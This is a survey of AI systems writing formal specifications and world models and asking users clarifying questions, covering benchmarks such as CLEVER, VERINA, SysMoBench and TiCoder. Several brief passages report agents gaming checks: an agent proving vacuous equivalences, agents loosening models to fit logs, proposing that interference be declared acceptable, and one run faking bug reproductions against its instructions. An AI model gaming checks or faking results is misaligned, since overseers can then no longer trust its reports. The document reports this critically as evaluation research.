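In 2025, researchers introduced two benchmarks that test whether AI systems can turn an English description into a specification, a program and a proof in Lean. One of them, CLEVER, has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. It accepts a specification only if the system proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems produced accepted specifications for 3 problems and completed every step for 1.

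Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 got specifications accepted for 67 problems and completed the whole path for 59, a large improvement on the earlier results. According to the agents' own reports, Claude had written a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems, and many of the rejections were due to faults in the reference specifications.

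The agents found flaws in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's authors accepted all the findings. In 48 cases, the flaw was a mistake in writing Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose a specification should require every item in a list to be positive. The correct version is "for every i, if i is a position in the list, then item i is positive". The mistaken version is "for every i, i is a position in the list and item i is positive". No finite list satisfies it, because some numbers are not positions in the list.

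A reference that no program can satisfy also breaks the equivalence test. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(f meets P on every input) ⇔ (f meets Q on every input).

If no program can meet either specification, P or Q, then "f meets P" and "f meets Q" are both false for every program f. The two specifications are then provably equivalent, even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Comparing P and Q separately for each input and output would prevent such proofs.

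Claude wrote programs for 34 of the flawed reference specifications and proved that the programs met them, so proving programs correct didn't expose every flawed specification either.

VERINA uses test cases to score answers to its 189 problems. A specification passes only if it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one (*Beyond Type-checking*, 2026). The original tests had an average of 6 correct and 13 wrong outputs per problem. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) increased these averages to 370 and 1,114, and GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 69% to 44% for writing specifications and from 97% to 86% for writing programs.

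Bai and colleagues wanted wrong outputs that would be hard to reject, so they had an AI system write bad programs that exploit gaps in AI-written specifications. One bad program, which is supposed to sort a list, reverses it instead. Reversing [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] also sorts it, so that input doesn't expose the program, and the larger suite needs other inputs too.

More tests can only lower an all-or-nothing score, and a specification fails if it accepts even one wrong output among a thousand. The larger suite also treats any output that differs from the reference program's as wrong, so it penalises specifications that allow other correct answers. Even so, the drop in scores probably reflects many real gaps in the specifications, because the bad programs are the kind a weak specification would accept.

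Claude's 159 valid specifications out of 161 are hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's 44%. The problems, models and methods of judging differ, and Claude worked as an agent with access to Lean. The CLEVER team confirmed the flaws in the reference specifications, but the validity of the generated ones rests on the agents' judgement and an inspection by Sosso and colleagues. An AI judge may approve a specification without considering an incorrect program that would satisfy it.

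### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests use single functions or contest programs a few dozen lines long. Tasks such as sorting a list need no description of the outside world, so they can't test whether a model omits part of it, such as a door. The precondition is usually the only assumption the model can get wrong. A specification for a whole system also has to combine many smaller contracts, and separate exercises can't test whether those contracts fit together.

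Some of the material may also be in the models' training data. CLEVER and the test by Yang and colleagues both use HumanEval, which dates from 2021. Wang and colleagues changed how their contest solutions take input and return results, which makes memorised code less useful, but the problems were public. Fan and colleagues wrote ten new programs to rule out leaks, but took the other 50 from VeriFast's public repository. Sosso and colleagues kept their generated solutions out of their public records so that future models wouldn't train on them.

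Benchmark builders also need a right answer for each problem, and they usually get one by choosing a single reading of it. In CLEVER, 13 problems had a sound reference that none of Claude's accepted readings matched. The usual cause was a choice about inputs at the edge of what the description covers. For example, the reference might let a program do anything with an empty list, while Claude's specification requires it to return zero. Either could be right, depending on who will use the program.

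Nobody was going to use these programs, and the models could not get clarification about the requirements, except in one experiment on VERINA. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems are more detailed than most real requirements. A request such as "keep the vaccines safe" is far vaguer, and different people might mean different things by it.

### Which failures stronger models fix

Newer AI systems write specifications that compile more often. In Yang and colleagues' test, 78% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications compiled, compared with 15% of GPT-4o's. On CLEVER, every specification from the three newer agents compiled.

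Failed proofs are becoming rarer too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model restored the missing proof hints in about 89% of the programs in the DafnyBench benchmark. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software-verification tasks. A failed proof is therefore better evidence that the program or the specification is wrong.

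It is less clear whether specifications are getting more faithful. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5's specifications let through far fewer faulty solutions than GPT-5.4-mini's, but hardly any more of them counted as correct. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models don't become much more faithful. That conclusion is shaky because the automatic method often can't classify GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications, and it left 303 unclassified. If all 303 were correct, GPT-5.5's rate of correct specifications would be 60% instead of 26%. People also classified a sample of 50 by hand and judged 15 correct, while the automatic method judged only 7 correct.

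Weak postconditions are clearly still a problem. When gpt-6.1-sol did not have the extra scores, three quarters of the harder Java methods lacked an adequate accepted specification. Much of this may be fixable, because Codex improved a lot once it had information about which part was too weak.

Better models won't remove differences between valid readings the way they can remove outright mistakes. When Sosso and colleagues gave Claude extra guidance and sample outputs, its outright mistakes fell from 10 to 2, but the number of specifications with a different valid reading rose from 22 to 31. They then asked it to write out all the reasonable readings of 105 problems, and only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced proved equivalent to the reference. A stronger model might list the readings more completely, but it would still have to find out which one its user wants.

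## Tests of AI systems that build models of real systems

A guarantee about a cold store or a database needs a world model. The person or AI system writing the model has to choose a language for it, and that choice affects which mistakes a reader is likely to notice.

### What each language shows and hides

TLA+, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed, describes a state machine. The writer lists the variables, gives their starting values and defines actions. Each action has a condition for when it may happen and states what it changes. A primed name stands for the next value, so one action of the cold store's controller might be

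T ≥ 6 ∧ compressor′ = "on" ∧ T′ = T.

A reader can see exactly what this step changes, but is more likely to miss that the writer has combined reading the thermometer and switching the compressor into a single step. The model therefore leaves out anything that can happen between the two in the real store.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, also describes actions, but for software that combines them into plans. An "unload crate" action might require the crate to be in the lorry and then put it on the dock. An action changes only what its description lists. This keeps models short, but if the writer forgets that crates warm up on the dock, the crates in the model stay cold, and nothing in the text shows that something is missing.

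| Language | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| State machines in TLA+ | Every variable and what each step changes | Events that the writer merged into one step |
| Planning models in PDDL | What each action needs and does | Forgotten effects, and changes that nobody's action causes |
| Timed and hybrid automata | Modes and deadlines and, in hybrid automata, an equation for each mode | What several automata do when they run together |
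| Petri nets | Where things wait and what can happen in parallel | Quantities such as temperature, which basic nets don't include |
| Probabilistic programs | Where chance enters and how likely each outcome is | Events that the program treats as independent but that occur together |
| Ordinary code used as a simulator | Any single history, by running the code | The full range of histories, and assumptions scattered through the code |

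Specifications written in ordinary code are practical because engineers can already read them. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an agent, based on OpenAI's Codex, that wrote executable specifications in C for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs.

### How an AI system builds a model

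In 2023 Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL models of household chores and other tasks. Software and people pointed out errors, and GPT-4 used their comments to correct the models. The models covered more than 40 actions, and an ordinary planner used the corrected versions to solve 48 tasks. In 2024 several groups had language models write Python simulators, known as code world models. They compared the simulators' predictions with recorded behaviour in games and control tasks, and had the language models revise the code where the two differed.

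Newer systems use the same loop of drafting, checking and repairing with less human help. *SpecMAS* turns written operating procedures into state machines and uses counterexamples to debug them. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, apply the loop to production software. Specula runs coding agents on a program's repository and produces TLA+ models without human help:

1. The agents collect invariants, which are rules that must hold in every state the program can reach. They have to cite evidence for each one, such as code, comments or bug reports.
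2. They choose variables that the invariants depend on. For a table shared by many threads, they kept the markers for each slot, because one rule says that no entry may be lost. They left out the function that assigns entries to slots.
3. They write the transitions, following the branches and updates in the code.
4. They add logging to the real program, run it and check that the model allows what happened.
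5. A model checker called TLC searches the model for states that break an invariant.
6. The agents repair the model, the invariants or the logging, and repeat the checks. They then try to reproduce any remaining violation in the real program.

Specula had to repair its model for all 48 systems it worked on. It also revised invariants for 36 of them and corrected the logging for 33. The median run took 3.7 hours and cost $57. Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, and developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported.

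Even after a model had passed the earlier checks, about half of the violations that reached the reproduction step came from mistakes in the model or the invariants. Trying to reproduce the violations in the real program exposed these mistakes. But this step can only detect mistakes that cause false alarms. If a model leaves out the behaviour that contains a bug, there is no violation to reproduce.

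About 87% of the invariants cite code or comments as evidence, and only 20% cite documentation or other literature. MongoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, can be set to report a write as committed before a majority of servers have saved it to disk. A stricter invariant from the textbook protocol would forbid this. The agents adopted the weaker rule because the revision history showed that MongoDB's developers had chosen it deliberately. That was reasonable here, but an agent that infers rules from code could also mistake a bug for a design choice. Someone who knows what the users need should therefore review the invariants, starting with the cited evidence.

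### Checking a model against logs

Step 4, trace validation, checks the model against a trace, which is a log of one run. The model passes if at least one of its histories matches the log. If the cold store's log shows a bigger temperature rise in one minute than the model allows, no history matches, and the model is missing something that happens in the real store.

Trace validation is much worse at finding surplus behaviour, which the model allows but the real system never shows. If somebody raised the disturbance bound from 0.05 to 5 °C a minute, the model would accept this log and almost any other. Missing behaviour is more dangerous for a guarantee, because a proof about a model with surplus behaviour still covers everything the real system does. However, the surplus may make a true specification impossible to prove, and it causes false alarms for people looking for bugs.

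AI systems are prone to add surplus behaviour because loosening a model is an easy way to make it fit a log. Specula's agents did this with Kudu, another database. A server that copies the leader's entries should delete its own later entries only if they conflict with the leader's. The agents repaired the model so that it deleted them every time, which matched the logs. But a delayed message could then erase an entry the servers had already committed, and TLC caught this because it broke an invariant. If no invariant had covered committed entries, the faulty repair would have passed both checks.

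Agents also make bad repairs when a model check fails. The newsletter Computer Things reports that when a check failed because two processes interfered with each other, an agent often proposed declaring the interference acceptable.

Engineers can test for surplus behaviour directly by turning the model's histories into test cases and checking that the real program can follow them. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes trying both this method and trace validation, which checks the real program's logs against the model, in 2020. A colleague of Davis's generated 4,913 tests from a model of how the company's mobile software merged conflicting edits to a list. These tests exercised every branch of the code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests. Trace validation of the main database failed after ten weeks. The logs never matched the model because one server replaced another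 as leader in a single step in the model, but in two steps in the real system.

Logs are often incomplete as well. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), TLC fills in values that a log leaves out. This saves work, but TLC may choose values that make a wrong model fit the log. A log that records only the number of steps barely tests the model. Sparse logs can still expose bugs. In one program, a coordinator was supposed to wait until every participant was ready, but it counted messages instead of participants, so a message sent twice could make it proceed too soon. Checking a log that contained only event names revealed this bug in less than a minute.

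Doing this work by hand has taken people much longer than Specula's few hours. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a Microsoft system whose model has 17 actions. Getting most of the logs to match the model took about two months of engineers' time, part of which went into improving TLC itself, and the engineers changed the model 107 times.

### SysMoBench

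Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) built these checks into *SysMoBench*, a benchmark of eleven programs of 175 to 5,360 lines. Four are parts of the Asterinas operating system that coordinate threads. Four are protocols that help servers agree with one another, taken from Etcd, Redis, Xline and ZooKeeper. A compiler generated the other three: a queue, a lock server and a data store.

SysMoBench scores each model in four stages:

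- **Syntax:** whether the model is valid TLA+.
- **Runtime:** the share of the model's actions that TLC can run without errors.
- **Conformance:** the share of the program's logged actions that the model reproduces.
- **Invariants:** the share of the benchmark's own rules that hold in the model.

In 2025, language models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock that makes threads wait their turn. On Etcd's protocol, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the last two stages of testing. Working directly from the source code, it scored 8% on conformance and 69% on invariants. The invariant score is less impressive than it looks because TLC could run only a quarter of the formal model's actions, which left fewer chances for the model to violate an invariant.

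In 2026 the team reran the test with newer language models and described the results in an article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers. The language models' syntax was nearly perfect, but their conformance scores were much lower. They often wrote the textbook version of a protocol instead of the one in the code. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept both. It also ignored messages from a later election round, whereas the real server catches up to that round and then processes them.

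Agents do better. The table gives the rerun's results alongside those from a later test of two agents, both using Claude Opus 4.8, on five other programs.

| Stage | Eleven language models, original programs | Plain agent, five other programs | Specula, the same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | nearly 100% for most | 100% | 100% |
| Runtime | 30–92% | 79% | 100% |
| Conformance | about 46% on average | 70% | 100% |
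| Invariants | about 41% on average | 84% | 100% |

SIGOPS reports that Specula also gets full marks for conformance and invariants on the benchmark's own tasks. Giving the plain agent the official TLA+ tools raised its overall score only from 81% to 82%. The Specula team concludes that the agent already knew TLA+ well enough but lacked feedback from running the software.

A model with full marks has reproduced the logged actions and satisfied the rules that the researchers supplied, but it may still be wrong about behaviour that never appeared in a log. In one run, the logs contained no examples of one of Asterinas's locking operations. In *Specula*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their models may differ from the code in ways they didn't catch.

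A high score can also hide a large difference in usefulness. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula scored 93% overall but found only 10 of the 62 bugs it found with Opus 4.8. In six cases it also faked a bug's reproduction by forcing the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

### Requirements for robots

Software is an unusually convenient thing to model because the AI system can read all the code and run it as often as it likes. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, worked from descriptions of physical systems instead. Their three cases are a robot that delivers coffee, a transport task guided by a user, and a factory production line. The target is UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which can also run many simulations and estimate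 how likely an event is. The query

P[<=60](<> delivered)

asks for the probability that the coffee arrives within 60 time units.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requirements and queries. It did not write the automata, which conventional software generated from a separate description of each system. The researchers tested three stages, giving each one correct input:

- **Extracting requirements from the description:** Gemini captured 43 of the 71 reference requirements at least partly. In the transport case, it missed the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue.
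- **Deciding which requirements the model can express:** It was right about 63 of 71, and kept 94% of those that the model can express.
- **Translating requirements into queries:** UPPAAL accepted 96% of the queries, and 78% counted as correct.

If errors at each stage were independent, only about 44% of the requirements would pass all three stages. The 78% figure depends heavily on an AI judge, which decided whether queries that differed from the reference meant the same thing. It approved all 25 such queries in the factory case, but only 6 of 19 in the other two cases combined. The researchers explain that many of the factory queries checked whether a task was marked as complete, while the reference checked the robot's position. These checks are equivalent only if the model marks tasks correctly, which a reviewer would have to confirm.

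The wider literature contains little evidence about physical systems. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 peer-reviewed articles published up to April 2026. Only seven used language models to write formal models for a model checker. In one of these, Saccon and colleagues built Markov decision processes, which give the probability of each outcome of an action. Their study follows naturally from the PDDL work because a solver then uses the model to find the best plan for a robot.

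In their review, Newcomb and Ochoa found that language models usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. Sixteen of the articles they reviewed reported strong or promising results, and five reported weak ones. Most used small examples, and several hardly tested whether the meaning was right. The newest language model in any of the articles was GPT-5, so the review is a better guide to how researchers test these systems than to what current ones can do.

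### Omissions and unknown numbers

SysMoBench specifies which actions the AI system should model and which it should leave out. For the spinlock, it requires locking, unlocking and waiting, and excludes details such as debugging output. This makes scores comparable, but it means the benchmark doesn't test the AI system's ability to decide what to leave out, which is one of the hardest parts of modelling. A model with too much detail has more states than the solver can search, and one with too little may omit the cause of an accident.

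Specula uses the invariants to decide what to model, and then makes smaller models for particular scenarios. One of these switches off server crashes so that TLC's search can focus on stale data. Any violation in the smaller model is also a violation in the full one, but if TLC finds none, the invariants could still fail when a server crashes. An auditor should therefore see a list of what each model switches off.

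For physical systems, part of the problem arises earlier, because the code may not mention everything the model needs to include. An agent that reads the cold store controller's code will find the thermometer and the compressor but not the door. It has to ask someone about the door or guess from general knowledge that there is one.

A model's numbers can be uncertain even when its structure is right. In the power-cut example, the store starts at 7 °C and becomes unsafe at 9 °C. Suppose staff log 100 minutes of past power cuts and the store warmed in nine of those minutes. If the minutes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of warming runs from about 4% to 16%, which puts the risk of reaching 9 °C between 0.2% and 3.7%. A certificate that uses the best estimate of 9% would put the risk at about 1%, but the true risk could be nearly four times that. It is safer to prove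 the bound for every value in the interval, and AI-written models could include such intervals by default.

Sometimes people don't know which structure is right either, and an AI system can write several candidate models. Suppose an expert gives three of them these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability that it is right | Risk of failure if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff always shut the door promptly | 90% | 0.1% |
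| They sometimes forget | 9% | 1% |
| The latch is broken | 1% | 50% |

The average risk is 0.68%, and almost three quarters of it comes from the broken latch. An auditor with little time should check the latch first, even though that candidate is the least likely. Requiring safety under all three candidates would be stricter, but there might be no controller that meets that requirement. Neither approach covers a fourth possibility that nobody wrote down.

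### Models that people can't read

Many AI systems learn a world model from data and store the state as a long list of numbers that have no individual meaning. Engineers cannot write a temperature limit such as "T ≤ 8" for such a model because none of the numbers represents temperature. They can train a second network to estimate temperature from the list, but that network then becomes part of the trusted base. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints often remain outside learned models.

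Zou also distinguishes predicting what will happen from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. In the cold store's logs, the compressor tends to be running when the air is warm, because warm air makes the controller switch it on. A model that learned only this correlation could predict the temperature fairly well from the compressor's setting, yet wrongly imply that switching the compressor off would cool the store. In a written model, the direction of cause and effect is explicit, so a reader can object to it.

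Written models can also become too long to read. The AI-written models in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark run from 75 to 508 lines. The Etcd model describes 2,159 lines of code in 385 lines, so it gives an auditor much less to read. The spinlock model takes 151 lines to describe 213, so an auditor gains little by reading it instead of the code. Even a short model can allow far more states than anyone could inspect. TLC visited 393 million states for one part of the blockchain software CometBFT.

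### Building from reviewed parts

Small models of each aspect of a system are easier to read than a single huge model, and Davis recommends writing them instead. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes how the company split its model of transactions into the servers' protocol and the storage engine beneath it. People can review the protocol using a short description of how the storage engine should behave, without reading the storage code. The engineers generated 87,143 tests from this description and ran them on the real engine in about 40 minutes to check that it behaves as described. The tests cover every state in a small case with two keys and two transactions, so they could miss a fault that requires a third transaction.

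This approach works as long as each part's guarantees satisfy the other parts' assumptions. Suppose one reviewer approves a cold-store model that assumes the door is never open for more than five minutes. Another approves a loading-bay model in which staff shut the door within five minutes, except during large deliveries. Both models may be accurate, but together they guarantee nothing during a large delivery. A solver can find this mismatch if both conditions are written in compatible terms. AI systems could draft these conditions for every part, so people would have much less to read than the full models.

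A solver can't find a connection between two systems if neither model includes it. Two cold stores might each recover safely from a power cut when modelled alone, but if they share a circuit, both compressors could start at once and blow the fuse. Somebody who knows the building has to check the whole list of parts for anything else they share.

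## Eliciting a specification by asking questions

An AI system that finds no mention of a door in the controller's code can ask the staff whether the store has one. It can also ask what they mean by "keep the store between 2 and 8 °C". People soon tire of questions, so the system should ask the most informative ones first.

### Choosing a case that separates the readings

One English requirement can have several plausible translations into temporal logic that aren't equivalent, as *LTLGuard* (2026) reports from its own tests. Suppose a drafting system has four readings of the 2-to-8 rule and considers them equally likely:

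- The air is always between 2 and 8 °C.
- The vaccines themselves are always between 2 and 8 °C.
- The air is between 2 and 8 °C, apart from excursions of up to ten minutes.
- The mean air temperature over each hour is between 2 and 8 °C.

The system chooses between the interpretations by describing an hour in the store that would be allowed under some but not others, and asking a pharmacist whether that hour would be acceptable.

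| What happens in the hour | Air always | Vaccines always | Ten-minute excursions | Hourly mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air at 9 °C for 20 minutes, then 5 °C; vaccines stay below 6 °C | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Air at 9 °C for 5 minutes, then 5 °C; vaccines stay below 6 °C | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Air at 5 °C throughout; a crate just off a lorry is at 12 °C | accept | reject | accept | accept |

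Information theory gives each question a value in bits. If the readings that accept a case have a combined probability of p, the answer yields on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

The 20-minute case splits the four readings two against two, so p is 1/2 and the answer yields one bit. The other cases split them one against three and yield about 0.81 bits each. Identifying the intended reading among four equally likely ones takes two bits, so two well-chosen questions can be enough.

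If the pharmacist rejects the 20-minute case, only "air always" and "ten-minute excursions" remain, and the five-minute case separates them. If the pharmacist accepts it, the warm crate separates "vaccines always" from "hourly mean". Starting with the five-minute case instead would take 2.25 questions on average and could take three.

The best first question depends on the probability of each reading. If the system assigns 70% to "air always" and 10% to each of the other readings, asking about the five-minute case yields an expected 0.88 bits of information, while asking about the 20-minute case yields 0.72.

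A solver can find these cases by searching for a history that satisfies one formula and violates another. If it proves that no such history exists, the two readings are equivalent and no question is needed. The search must also cover histories that the world model rules out. In the four-line cold-store model, the air always stays between 3.75 and 6.15 °C, so all three readings about air hold in every history the model allows. They differ only in histories it rules out, such as one with an open door.

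Two questions cannot identify the right reading if it isn't on the list. Suppose the pharmacist cares about the air temperature and would tolerate half an hour of warmth but no cold at all. The pharmacist accepts the 20-minute case and the warm crate, so the system chooses "hourly mean". That rule would allow ten minutes at −12 °C in an hour otherwise at 6 °C, because the mean is 3 °C.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) also treats clarification as a choice among candidate readings, but leaves the completeness of the list to be evaluated separately. This is a serious gap, because when Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of benchmark problems, very few matched the reference. A simple precaution is to finish by asking about a case that the remaining reading accepts but a sensible person might reject, such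 as the ten minutes at −12 °C.

### From query learning to TiCoder

Dana Angluin gave this kind of questioning a mathematical basis in 1987. In Angluin's model, a learner questions a teacher to work out an unknown rule that accepts some sequences of symbols and rejects others. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rule accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it fails. Using both kinds of query, the learner can efficiently identify any rule that a finite-state machine can express.

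The pharmacist who judges an hour in the cold store is answering a membership query. An equivalence query would ask the pharmacist to audit the whole specification, which is the task the questions were supposed to make easier. But membership queries alone can take impractically many steps, because a rule may make an exception for one sequence in a million, and the learner would have to find it by chance.

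In 2010 Susmit Jha and colleagues used a related method for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Their tool finds a program that fits all the examples so far. A solver then looks for a second program that also fits, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The user supplies the right output for this "distinguishing input", which rules out at least one of the two programs. The process repeats until the solver can't find such a second program.

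TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, brings the idea to AI-written Python. Solvers can't reliably find distinguishing inputs for arbitrary Python programs, so a language model proposes them:

1. The language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
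3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, and shows it to the user.
4. The user says whether a correct program should pass, or that the input makes no sense. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

Lahiri gives the example of finding the elements two lists share. TiCoder asks the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate program that keeps duplicates.

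Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, ran a study with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. Participants did three tasks, each with a different assistant. One assistant listed the five programs, another first asked the participant to judge two tests, and the third showed only the test inputs and asked for the outputs.

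| | No questions | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Mean time, in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Judging tests more than doubled the success rate, a statistically significant difference. The improvement from supplying outputs was not significant, and neither were the differences in time. Answering the tests correctly also left only three or four programs to choose from, but this alone explains little of the gain, since it would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to at most 33%. The tests probably helped people understand the task and gave them something to run.

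The study is small, its tasks are short, and the researchers chose tests that were sure to catch at least one faulty program. For a larger trial, they used each problem's reference program to answer the questions. GPT-4-32k's success rate on the MBPP benchmark rose from 67% to 82% after one question, but only to 84% after five. For about 13% of the problems, none of the model's 100 candidate programs was correct, so no answer could have identified a correct one.

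Real people also give wrong answers, and one wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Suppose the pharmacist answers each of the two questions about the cold store correctly nine times out of ten. The system then reaches the right reading 81% of the time. Asking three variants of each question and taking the majority answer would raise this to 94% if the mistakes were independent, but it would take six questions. The mistakes are not independent if the pharmacist has misunderstood "excursion", because the same misunderstanding will affect all three variants. A "don't know" button adds less work, and Fakhoury and colleagues consider it imperative that users can skip a test.

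### Questions before writing Lean

TiCoder's users judge tests for short programs. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) examined whether questions improve full formal specifications. It used the 189 Lean tasks in *VERINA*, which scores a specification on correct and wrong outputs. An AI agent read each task, listed the decisions it left open and asked either up to three or up to ten questions. The agent then wrote a fuller English description, and a second model used that to write the Lean specification.

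Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and, in a separate role, answered them. The answering model played a developer who could see the reference specification, the reference program and the test inputs. It could not write Lean or copy the reference conditions word for word, but it could describe them in English. The results therefore come from questioning an unusually well-informed and patient respondent.

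| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The changes range from −4.2 to +6.3 percentage points, and none is statistically significant. The agent asked roughly seven questions per task with a limit of ten and 2.6 with a limit of three, but the extra questions brought no overall gain for any model. Each row has its own set of dialogues, so the table can't show which model makes the best use of the same answers.

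Surprisingly, answers based on the reference could make results worse. The losses were mostly in postconditions. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the Lean after up to ten questions, 19 fewer postconditions passed the test for being too weak and 15 fewer passed the test for being too strict. Much of this drop may come from trouble writing valid Lean, since a specification that doesn't compile fails every test, and the number that compiled fell from 162 to 145. Among those that compiled, the share that passed rose from 70% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 5's losses are harder to explain this way, because almost as many of its specifications compiled after ten questions as before.

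Some gains from asking questions don't reflect a better understanding of the requirement. For a program that finds the longest common prefix of two lists, the specification written without questions looks right: it requires the result to be a prefix of both lists, and no other common prefix to be longer. It failed because *VERINA*'s evaluator couldn't decide some of the tests. After the dialogue, Gemini expressed the same requirement in terms of the next character in each list, which the evaluator could check.

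In that dialogue, the agent asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what each one was, and the simulated developer listed all five. A pharmacist could not have answered those questions. The experiment also didn't compare the agent's way of choosing questions with any other, so it doesn't test the method of finding cases where the readings disagree.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes software that questions the programmer when two likely translations of an assertion remain. It finds concrete values on which the translations differ, such as the insertion of a null element, and uses the programmer's answer to choose between them. In the experiments, however, the answers came from a program that had the correct translation. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask questions, also uses a simulated user, which replies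 from prepared scripts.

### When people answer

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asks people questions about English requirements that are to be written in signal temporal logic. It first looks for vague requirements, which lack a number, a time or part of a condition, and asks for the missing information. It then looks for ambiguous requirements, which have two or more plausible meanings. To write a question about an ambiguity, it generates several formulas, translates them back into English and compares them with the original requirement. Ten people answered its questions in the study, all of them graduate students or researchers with at least three years' experience of the logic.

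An agent can only ask about an ambiguity it detects. On the study's own test set for ambiguity, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 54% of requirements correctly, compared with 72% for three computer science students with some training and 93% for a detector trained for the task. With questions from ClarifySTL, 91% to 98% of the final formulas for defective requirements were correct, depending on the defect and the dataset. When Claude Sonnet 4 was prompted to do the whole task, 61% to 82% were correct.

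The participants answered questions about other people's requirements, taken from existing datasets, so the study doesn't establish whether the questions would draw out their own intentions. Three participants handled each requirement, and any two participants' answers about the same requirement led to different formulas about 13% of the time.

A good answer can also go missing between the dialogue and the formula. The worked example in *ClarifySTL* starts with this requirement: between 10 and 150 seconds, if x₁ exceeds 0.2, then x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. In reply to two questions, the user gives the value 0.5 for the decrease and explains that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

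F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The formula's "always" covers seconds 0 to 30, no matter when x₁ crosses the threshold. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ more than a minute too early and leaves it unrestricted after the crossing. The question about the decrease was also ambiguous about whether x₂ should fall by 0.5 or to 0.5, and the formula requires only that x₂ be below 0.5. The user answered both questions and still got the wrong specification. Showing the user one more case, with x₁ rising above 0.2 at 100 seconds, would have exposed the timing error.

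### Knowledge that nobody thinks to mention

Specialists leave out what seems too obvious to state, and requirements researchers were writing about this tacit knowledge by the early 1990s. Showing them concrete cases can bring some of it out, because people often recognise a bad outcome even when they can't state the rule it breaks.

But a system builds its cases from the variables it already has. Light damages some vaccines, but none of the three hours in the table mentions light, so the pharmacist has no reason to bring it up. An open question, such as "What was the last thing that made you throw stock away?", might prompt the pharmacist to mention it. Nobody can calculate in advance how many bits an open question will yield, because there is no list of possible answers. A sensible interviewer would use open questions to add to the list of readings, and use concrete cases to choose from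 it.

The reasons behind an answer are worth recording too. A pharmacist may reject the warm crate because the vaccines are too hot, or because new stock should wait in quarantine whatever its temperature. The rejection alone gives the system the same information in both cases, but the second reason requires a new rule about quarantine.

### Leading questions and false reassurance

Showing people a proposed answer can change how they respond to a question. In one of TiCoder's tasks, a program had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. When the assistant showed the input [1, 2, 4, 6] with the correct output, 0, every participant agreed with it. When the assistant hid the output, half of them answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people who agreed with a correct output might not have caught a wrong one. The worry is reasonable, although in another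 task the assistant showed only wrong outputs and everyone who saw them rejected them.

A drafting system that asks "The air can reach 9 °C for five minutes, as is normal, can't it?" will probably get a yes. It could instead describe what happens during the hour without saying whether it is acceptable, and vary whether "yes" or "no" supports the interpretation it rates most likely. Asking people to supply the answer removes the hint but is harder for them, as the lower success rate with hidden outputs suggests.

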